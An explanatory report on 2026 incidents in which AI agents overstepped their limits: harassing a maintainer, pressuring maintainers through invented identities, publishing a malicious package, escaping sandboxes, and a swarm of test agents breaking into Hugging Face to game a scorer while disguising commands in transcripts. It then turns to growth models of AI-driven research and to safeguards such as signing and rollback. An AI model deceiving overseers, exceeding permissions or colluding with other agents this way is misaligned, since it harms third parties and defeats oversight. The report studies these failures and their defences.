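In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. At first, only its operator knew who was running it. The case drew wide attention because it happened in public. In several later incidents, the companies running the agents took days or months to find out what the agents had done.

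### Pressure on maintainers

The volunteer was Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. As the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounted, the agent proposed a small speed improvement in response to a task labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the proposal because matplotlib's maintainers require a person to be involved in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him by name and, 404 Media reported, accused him of "gatekeeping".

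Shambaugh knew about the attack at once, but finding out who was responsible took longer. The agent stayed active on GitHub for days before its operator came forward anonymously and, according to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, described it as a social experiment. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the agent had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator then shut it down and deleted the machine it ran on.

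It is unclear how much of this the agent did unprompted. Shambaugh suggested that the operator might have told it to retaliate, or that the agent might have developed this behaviour from the file that describes its personality, which OpenClaw agents can rewrite. If the agent's own changes to that file led to the attack, this would be a case of harmful self-modification, but deleting the machine made that harder for outsiders to check. 404 Media was more sceptical and called it an "alleged AI agent". The pressure didn't work, and the maintainers later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile to be worth having.

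People had already shown that pressure on a maintainer can work. XZ Utils is a set of compression programs included in most versions of Linux, and for years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to contribute useful changes. The next year, several accounts that were probably fake complained about slow progress and urged Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer, and in February and March 2024 released two versions with a hidden backdoor. If these had spread widely, whoever held the backdoor's key could have run commands on a large share of the world's servers.

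Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident. He was testing a database and noticed that logging in to his machine took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and warned a public security mailing list on March 29, about five weeks after the first bad release. Linux distributors quickly returned to older versions, before the backdoor reached the stable releases that most servers use. Part of the backdoor was in the packaged release but not in the repository, so a reviewer who read only the repository would not have seen the whole attack. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan.

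In July 2026, an AI agent tried something similar over a few days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could break into a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

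The maintainer refused the code. Separately, AISI's security team received an alert on July 28 about data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, but agents had been taking unsanctioned actions since July 25. AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. Because the alert came from general network monitoring, AISI is also adding monitoring that can block such actions during a test.

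AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI found no real-world harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI declined interview requests, so the public has to rely mainly on AISI's own account.

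### Changes that reached other people's computers

An attacker who steals the right credentials can release code without a maintainer's approval. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used Python library that lets programs call models from many AI companies. They uploaded the versions directly to PyPI, the public registry where developers get Python software, bypassing review in LiteLLM's repository. The malicious code stole passwords and keys from computers that installed it.

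Callum McMahon, a developer at FutureSearch, discovered the malicious code when a bug in it made his computer run out of memory. PyPI blocked the malicious versions within hours. The maintainers linked the stolen credentials to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner they used on their own code. As with XZ Utils, a side effect revealed the attack, and better-written malicious code might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

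Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, published a malicious package on the real PyPI during a security exercise. Anthropic had told the model to break into a fictional company's systems and said that it had no internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans packages for malicious code, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the security company's infrastructure.

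PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package, but Anthropic didn't learn of the incident until it reviewed old test records. It began the review on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

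Early in its reasoning, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing the package on the real internet would be unacceptable. It then wrongly concluded that the environment was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but says the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour. In another incident, Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic cautions that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison.

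OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder incident, in which the published change was useful. A model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun contest, trying to cut the number of training steps. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask for submissions on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published an improved training method.

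OpenAI closed the submission "quickly", though OpenAI doesn't say who noticed the submission or when. By then other contestants had seen the method. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. So people and other agents continued to build on a change that one AI agent had published without permission, even after the original submission was closed. A change with a hidden fault could have spread in the same way, as long as it improved the contest score.

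OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of actions can be harmful even when each one looks acceptable. When OpenAI replayed earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out.

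The company published this account on July 20. It wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access to the model. That statement covered the monitored use of one model. On the same day, OpenAI's security staff found evidence that agents in other, less closely monitored tests had broken into Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face had made the attack public four days before. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company's AI-assisted monitoring had detected an intrusion by a swarm of agents, but the company didn't know who was running them or which model they used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI disclosed its own involvement on July 21.

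The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can find and exploit software flaws. Each was meant to work in isolation. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a message board they had improvised in an internal software store. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

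Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already found a way to produce the required answers by cheating, but they assumed in their reasoning that the automatic scorer would also check how they got the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

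The agents shared information and tools but didn't rewrite their own weights or the scaffold they ran on, so this was not a case of self-modification. In an OpenAI training run that led to the main model involved, attempts to get around the rules became more common, and the training process then reinforced them. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the later tests.

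The incident also shows why it is hard to supervise many agents by checking them individually. Over about five days, the agents sent an average of one message or file every six seconds. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, gave out roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to the coordinator. Some agents agreed to risk failing their own tasks so that the others could learn from the result.

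Agents also influenced one another's decisions about what was allowed. One agent paused because it had reasoned that the planned action was unauthorised. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Some agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in. A safety test of any one agent alone would probably not have revealed this behaviour.

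The agents' transcripts were not entirely reliable either. In about 7% of those that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents ran one command but made it look as if they had run another. These were small trials meant to fool the scorer, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But people also rely on transcripts to investigate incidents, so the same technique could mislead them.

OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem sooner. The dates below come mainly from the company's two reports:

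| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response were not aware of the board |
| June 27 | A security alert led staff to agents using the board during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 4 to 7 | Heavy agent activity crashed the software store | OpenAI rebuilt the store, which also erased the board, and resumed testing |
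| July 8 | Agents created a new board and regained internet access | OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning weren't running on these tests |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on July 16 |
| July 19 and 20 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems revealed the agents' activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and traced the attack to its agents |

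Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. The responders to the June alert did find the message board, so better detection alone would not have helped if they didn't recognise its importance or report it to someone who would stop the test.

OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That seems plausible, but the company improved its monitoring already knowing what to look for, and the estimate doesn't show how many false alarms staff would have had to handle. OpenAI also now says that staff should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

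Shutting everything down took several days. In its technical report, OpenAI says it had stopped all reported work with the main model's family by July 23, but found another version still running on July 29. Hugging Face closed the holes the agents had used and replaced stolen credentials. It found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models. People could have built many derivatives on an altered model. The agents did reach some of Hugging Face's private source code and propose a change there, but nobody merged the change.

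While investigating the attack, Hugging Face tried to analyse it with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

### How much the incidents reveal about the risk

These incidents prove that such failures can happen, but they are not a useful basis for estimating how often. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), and Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 (about one in 23,500). AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, while Anthropic's total includes every run it reviewed in which the model could have obtained access. AISI's ten runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on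 GitHub that later agents found and used.

The results are also hard to apply to commercial products, because AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI had all reduced the usual safeguards to measure what their models could do. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions. The incidents are better evidence about the risk inside AI companies and test laboratories, where people run models with weaker safeguards. The matplotlib case happened outside a test, but it involved a single agent and an operator whose role is uncertain.

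The public also knows only about incidents that someone noticed and chose to disclose. Anthropic might not have found its three incidents if OpenAI's disclosure hadn't prompted it to look, so a company that reports none may not have searched its records. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that the two companies' disclosures, nine days apart, didn't establish a pattern across the industry.

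Outsiders may be able to check only part of a disclosed incident. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13 (Fortune, 2026), so information about the missed warnings in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI's own account. The company could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They spent six days on site. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation into causes, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

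In most of these cases, people or systems on the receiving end noticed the problem or blocked the change. Maintainers rejected proposals, PyPI removed a package, and Hugging Face detected an intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. That is some evidence for checking changes where they arrive as well as where they originate. But the list is biased towards detected incidents, because it would not include a harmful change that both sides missed.

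## Models and forecasts of how AI-written improvements change the pace of development

An AI system that helps to write its successor could speed up the next improvement, because the successor may be better at the same work. But researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more effort. Economists describe both effects with a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995, and much of the dispute over the future pace of AI is about what values to use for the model's parameters.

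### The basic growth model

Let A be the level of AI software. If A doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. Let R be research effort, which can come from people or AI. Then:

growth rate of A = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If λ is 0.6, a tenfold increase in effort speeds up progress only about fourfold, partly because researchers duplicate one another's work. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A slows further progress by about 29% unless effort rises.

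While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire and equip them. Now suppose that AI does all of it and R rises in step with A. This could happen if software that is twice as efficient let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The equation becomes:

growth rate of A = k · A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The next table works through two made-up cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

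| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 7% less | 11% more |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 6.4 months | 31 months |
| Total time for ten doublings | 7.5 years | 16.7 years |

Growth can therefore accelerate for a long time without changing dramatically. With β at 0.5, the pace takes seven and a half years to double. If the equation held forever, A would become infinite after about 15 years, so some limit must slow growth before then.

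λ and β are hard to measure separately, but only their ratio determines whether growth speeds up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that when progress has been steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. They estimate that both A and R have roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1, exactly on the boundary. The model also shows a gap in Good's argument that a machine able to design better machines would set off an explosion. If β is larger than λ, AI can do all the research and progress still slows down.

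### Work that AI doesn't speed up

R may not rise in step with A if AI can do only part of the research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster while the other 20 days stay the same. The project now takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could never be more than five times faster.

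*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways in which better AI could help. Greater efficiency gives a company more AI labour from the same chips, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If 20 days of a 100-day project need people, and AI does the rest ten times faster than they would, the whole project goes 3.6 times faster. Making AI a hundred times faster than people raises the overall speedup to 4.8. Having AI take over ten of the 20 human days raises it to 5.3, even at the original AI speed. More copies of the same AI researcher help less and less, unless later versions can also take over some of the remaining human work.

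The arithmetic assumes people keep doing the same mix of work. If code takes very little time to write, researchers might test ten designs instead of spending a week choosing one, and the gain would be larger.

Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for a related reason. AI may be very good at improving one part of a training system and poor at improving another. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, for example, can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Progress could therefore be rapid for a while, then stall once most of the remaining cost comes from parts that AI can't improve.

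### The dispute over computing power

AI research also needs chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. If AI multiplies the number of ideas but the company has no more chips, it may have to delay testing most of them.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that better software alone could produce an intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then modelled how large the first speedup might be and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. Both papers rely heavily on the same earlier estimates of returns to research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

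Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution (σ) between chips and research work, meaning how well one can replace the other. If σ is high, a company short of chips can make up for them with more research work. If σ is zero, it needs both in fixed proportions, as a bicycle factory needs two wheels for every frame, so extra AI researchers achieve nothing without extra chips.

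In the baseline model, computing power and research labour came out as strong substitutes. After allowing for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI models, the elasticity of substitution (σ) was about zero, meaning that extra labour could not make up for a shortage of computing power. If a company's computing power grows tenfold, but training its largest model also takes ten times as much, the company can run only the same number of full-size experiments as before. The dispute therefore depends heavily on how often researchers need full-size experiments.

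One reply is that better software makes experiments cheaper, and that researchers can learn a lot from small ones. That works only if results from small models carry over to large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that software progress before the fine-tuning stage has been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. To show what this could mean, they give an extreme formula in which T is training compute:

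capability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until the company has more computing power. A more hopeful explanation is that researchers may have looked for methods suited to large models because they expected more chips each year. If the supply stopped growing, they might look for and find other methods.

Whitfill and Wu had little data on companies' computing power and wages, and the newer paper, which they co-wrote with Cunningham and others, describes their results as inconclusive. It suggests a direct test in which a company randomly assigns different amounts of labour and computing power to its teams. The LessWrong post *An apple picking model for AI R&D* expresses doubt that such experiments will settle the matter soon. Today's agents probably can't complete the whole research cycle, so their gains would shrink over time,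 even if the gains from a later system that could complete it would not.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how much research effort actually responds to better software. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. By their estimate, doubling A adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If each extra point raises research effort by a fraction x, the feedback sustains itself when:

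(λ/β) × 6.5 × x > 1

The 6.5 is the 4.5 points per doubling converted to natural logarithms. If λ/β is 1, x must be more than about 0.15, so a model that scores one point higher has to make research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and dates from February 2025. If AI made almost no difference to research then and quadruples it now, as Anthropic's staff said in the survey about Mythos Preview, each point adds about 9%. The left side of the formula is then about 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires.

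The staff probably overstated their gains. If AI had only doubled their output, the figure would be about 4% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort still triples, λ/β rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the feedback would already sustain itself. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold, and effort has probably grown faster than that. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months.

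The calculation is therefore only weak evidence that the feedback is too small to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call it a rough estimate. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so self-sustaining acceleration could begin soon even if their current figure is right. The condition leaves out the extra chips that companies can buy as their revenue grows, which would speed progress further.

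The feedback may also strengthen some abilities much more than others. A company can easily check whether new training code runs faster, and AI can generate many maths problems and keep those with verified answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that such synthetic data has worked well in fields where checking is easy, but that systems will probably need new methods to learn from the little data available elsewhere. AI could improve rapidly at programming and mathematics but slowly at work that nobody can score automatically.

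### Whether development has already accelerated

Some company leaders think development is accelerating. Transformer quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as writing that "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening". *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) cites METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete, based on the time a person would need. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early 2026.

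This growth is very fast, but its rate hardly changed from 2022 to 2025, with yearly increases of 8-fold, 10-fold and 9-fold. Without AI's help, progress might have slowed as improvements got harder to find. The measure is also becoming less useful because it is hard to build a reliable set of tasks that take people several days.

After Anthropic introduced Mythos, Todd reviewed the evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and concluded that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun. Mythos seemed to be ahead of the trend, especially on tasks for agents, but it was only one model. The jump could have come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic might not be able to repeat.

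METR later used Anthropic's internal data to examine an acceleration that began in late 2025. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. METR's analysis is stronger evidence than staff estimates of their own productivity, but it used Anthropic's own measure of capability, and outsiders can't check the data.

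AI can cause 80% of an acceleration without doing 80% of the research. If progress rose from 10 points a year to 15 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, it would have added four of the 15 points. The acceleration may also fade. In the basic model, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, progress immediately becomes about 50% faster if AI doubles research effort once. If effort then stays constant, progress returns to its old pace by the time A has risen 2.3-fold. To show that the feedback sustains itself, researchers would need evidence that the faster pace continues without more people or chips.

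In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The figure of 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues implies that less than a doubling would be enough. According to Noahpinion, Naam relies partly on OpenAI data that show AI automating only short pieces of research, and on the lack of any visible acceleration in overall progress. METR's report weakens the second point, at least for Anthropic. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

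The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up but find that each unit of progress takes more research spending than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes that in mathematics, models went quickly from failing at simple sums to solving major problems, and he expects something similar in AI research. His comparison fits research with quick, reliable tests better than it fits the open-ended projects on which Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed.

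### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to interviews about what they expected. They interviewed the 25 who agreed for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

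In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) reports that 20 of 25 people named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would make other dangers worse by leaving people less time to respond. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. The group agreed much less about what would happen next. Of the 21 people with a clear view, 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. But 16 of the 25 expressed doubt at some point that progress would be "recursive", with improvements building on one another and growth speeding up.

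The interviewees' doubts often matched the bottlenecks in the models. Eleven mentioned computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since an AI model can easily produce many ideas.

Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company staff may have seen rapid progress that outsiders learn about later. People who believe in the technology may also be more likely to join these companies, which may have commercial reasons to exaggerate. All of these explanations could be true, so we can't tell from the disagreement which group is right.

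Field and colleagues looked for varied opinions instead of drawing a random sample, and only 14% of those they invited took part. One author developed the categories alone, and the team used Claude to sort some of the answers. The numbers are therefore a poor estimate of what AI researchers believe, but the interviews are useful for the reasons people gave. The views are also about a year old. Since then, according to Field, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement that their employers "could be close to automating AI research".

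### Dated forecasts

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Condition or caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, August 2025 | Powerful AI that companies could build by the end of 2026, with many copies running in 2027 | Many things could prevent it |
| METR's forecasting study, August 2025 | A 20% chance (experts) or 8% chance (superforecasters) that growth in effective compute triples by 2029 | A pilot study; the figures are medians |
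| Clark, May 2026 | A 60% chance by the end of 2028 of an AI system able to build its own successor | Concerns what the system could do, not how fast progress would then be |
| Naam, September 2026 | No sudden explosion to superintelligence soon | A breakthrough or better data could change this |
| Mowshowitz, late 2026 | Slightly less than a 50% chance of fully automated AI research in 2027, and probably something close to it by the end of 2028 | The 2028 forecast assumes that nobody slows development |
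| Christiano, late 2026 | Very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months | He wants a pause until alignment and security are much better |

Clark's first forecast appears in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*. Cunningham and colleagues report the results of METR's study. The last two forecasts come from *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that also describes the views of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Effective compute combines computing power with software efficiency.

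These forecasts are about different events, so more than one could be right. A company might automate AI research by 2028, as Clark considers likely, and progress might still not explode, as Naam expects. The 20% and 8% forecasts are about the speed of progress and give little information about who or what does the research.

The late-2026 forecasts followed METR's report on Anthropic, and Mowshowitz complains that some people overreacted to it. A single company's recent data can justify moving a forecast earlier, but it doesn't show how many doublings will follow before something slows them down. The cause of a slowdown might not be technical. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

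### Whether outside modifiers add to the pace

The models mostly treat research effort as one total, but much of the world's AI work happens outside the leading companies. Outsiders add to R at the frontier only if the leading companies can use what they discover. If ten thousand people independently try the same change to an agent's memory, they add little knowledge, especially if nobody publishes the failures. λ may therefore be lower for people and AIs working separately than for a company that can see all its own experiments.

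According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, hundreds of AI start-ups have raised at least $100 million each, yet OpenAI and Anthropic still seem to set the pace and direction of AI development. We should expect this if full-size experiments matter as much as they do in Whitfill and Wu's second model, because most developers outside the leading companies can't afford them.

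Outsiders can contribute more to scaffolds and small training programs, which are cheap to change and test. A company can copy a useful public method within days, as other contestants did when OpenAI's agent published its improvement to the NanoGPT speedrun. Outsiders mostly can't learn from companies in the same way, because they can't read the companies' private code.

Much outside work spreads existing abilities. Transformer reports that smaller companies can get the benefit of several times their own computing power by training on the outputs of larger models, a method called distillation. This helps them catch up, but it doesn't by itself produce a model better than the one they copied. 凤凰网 reports that, according to Hugging Face's autumn report, open models were two to five months behind closed ones in performance. If the lag is four months and the length of tasks that AI can do doubles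 every four months, open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. If the doubling time fell to two months and the lag stayed the same, they could handle tasks only a quarter as long.

The lag may also be longer than comparisons of public models suggest. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to use models only internally once they can do AI research, and four expected companies to release them publicly. If companies keep these models internal, outsiders could be four months behind the models that companies sell but much further behind the models that companies use to build the next generation.

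Wide access could still speed up development by giving AI systems more varied experience. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research might not quickly produce general ability, because a system also needs practice in the real world. If so, a hospital that adapts an open model to its own work might discover things that a coding agent in a laboratory could not. Those discoveries would speed up frontier development only if the hospital shared its data or methods, and it would often have good reasons not to share them.

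## Ways to check, trace and undo changes, and who is legally responsible

A faulty change does harm only if nobody stops it, and the harm often continues until someone undoes the change. Software engineers have long experience with stopping and undoing faulty changes, though mostly in code that people wrote.

Suppose a coding agent edits its own scaffold to save each failed command in a log, which it reads before trying again. The agent finishes more tasks as a result. But some of the commands contain passwords, and every program on the computer can read the log.

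### Checks before a change is merged

One safeguard is to limit which files the agent can write to. In its Secure Software Development Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends giving people and programs only the access to code that they need. The agent in the example has to edit its own tools, so such a limit would allow this change, but it would stop the agent from also editing its tests, its permissions or the system that releases new versions. Software has to enforce the limit, because an agent may not follow instructions. The DGM agent that removed its markers had been told to leave them alone. Limits matter a great deal inside AI companies, because research agents there have an insider's access to sensitive code, data and models, as Sarma and colleagues point out. An attacker who took control of one of these agents could subtly influence later AI systems.

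A test could catch the password fault by making a command that contains a fake password fail, then searching every widely readable file for that password. The agent must not be able to change this test, or it could pass by exempting the log from the search. In the permission experiments, protected tests dealt with the faults they covered but let through a few programs that failed in other ways. Many developers would think of adding a password test only after the first leak.

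A reviewer might ask a question that no test covers, such as who can read the log. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, maintains the best-known standard for this kind of check, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). SLSA's highest level for source code requires two trusted people to agree to each change. If one person starts an agent and then approves its work, only one person has been involved, and that person may not have read the code. Review stopped the malicious code that AISI's agent proposed, but it was little use at XZ Utils, where the attacker had become a trusted maintainer. Review also becomes less thorough as agents produce more changes for the same number of reviewers.

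### Signed records and inventories

Provenance shows where a piece of software came from, so people can detect a substitution and trace a fault to its source. It doesn't show whether a change is good. The usual tool is a digital signature. A program computes a hash, a short number that changes if anything in a file changes, and the publisher signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one the publisher signed.

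SLSA also has levels for the build, the step that turns source code into a finished package:

| Build level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the package was made | Honest mistakes, though the record is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service signs the record | Changes to the package after the build |
| 3 | The service isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from it | Tampering during the build |

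These records would have helped in two of the earlier incidents. The XZ Utils release contained a file that wasn't in the repository, and an automatic build from the repository would have left it out. The attackers who uploaded malicious versions of LiteLLM bypassed the repository, so their packages would have lacked a valid record of being built from it. That protects users only if their installation software refuses packages without such a record.

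A signature also doesn't prove that software is safe. In an attack uncovered in 2020, intruders altered SolarWinds' network software, Orion, while the company was building it. SolarWinds then signed the altered version as usual, and up to 18,000 customers received it.

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released the first stable version of a tool for signing AI models. It computes a hash for each of a model's files and signs the list of hashes, so users can detect any change made to the weights after signing. The signature doesn't show how fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour. A modified model has different hashes, so it needs its own signature, and users can trace its origins only if each person or AI that modified it truthfully named the model they started from.

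A software inventory, or "software bill of materials", lists a program's components with their versions and suppliers. Its value became clear in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a small logging library used in a huge number of programs. Many organisations didn't know which of their systems contained it. A federal review board reported that one US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The two main inventory formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can now list models and training datasets too. With a complete inventory, someone who downloaded a fifth-generation derivative of IBM's Granite could see all its ancestors, not just the immediate parent.

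In the example of the agent with the password log, an inventory would help the developer find every product that contains the faulty version. If the provenance record identifies the agent and the person who ran it, investigators could also check their other changes.

### Gradual release, rollback and recall

A developer can give a new version to 1% of users, watch for trouble and then widen the release. If 10,000 people each run one task, a fault that affects one task in 1,000 will appear about ten times, but one that affects one task in 100,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing. The password log could go unnoticed even though it affects many users, because nothing crashes.

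Releasing updates gradually can limit the damage from a faulty one. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its Windows customers at once. A bug in its checking program had let the update through. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The company has since released such updates in stages.

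Gradual release can also miss a fault that users like. In April 2025 OpenAI tried an update to its GPT-4o model on a small group, and the results looked good. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began a rollback three days after the release. It could restore the old version for everyone at once because the model ran on the company's own servers.

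Rolling back the agent's scaffold would stop new passwords from entering the log. It wouldn't remove the old ones or reveal which programs had read them, so the developer would also have to clear the log and get users to change their passwords. The developer also needs to check the older version because, as the permission experiments showed, it may no longer be safe under the current rules.

A recall deals with faulty versions that people have already installed on their own machines. Removing a package from a public registry stops new downloads but leaves installed copies running. The developer has to reach those users through an automatic update or a warning, but many open-source developers don't know who their users are.

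### Safeguards once the weights are public

Publishing a model's weights weakens these safeguards to different degrees:

| Safeguard | What remains after publication |
|---|---|
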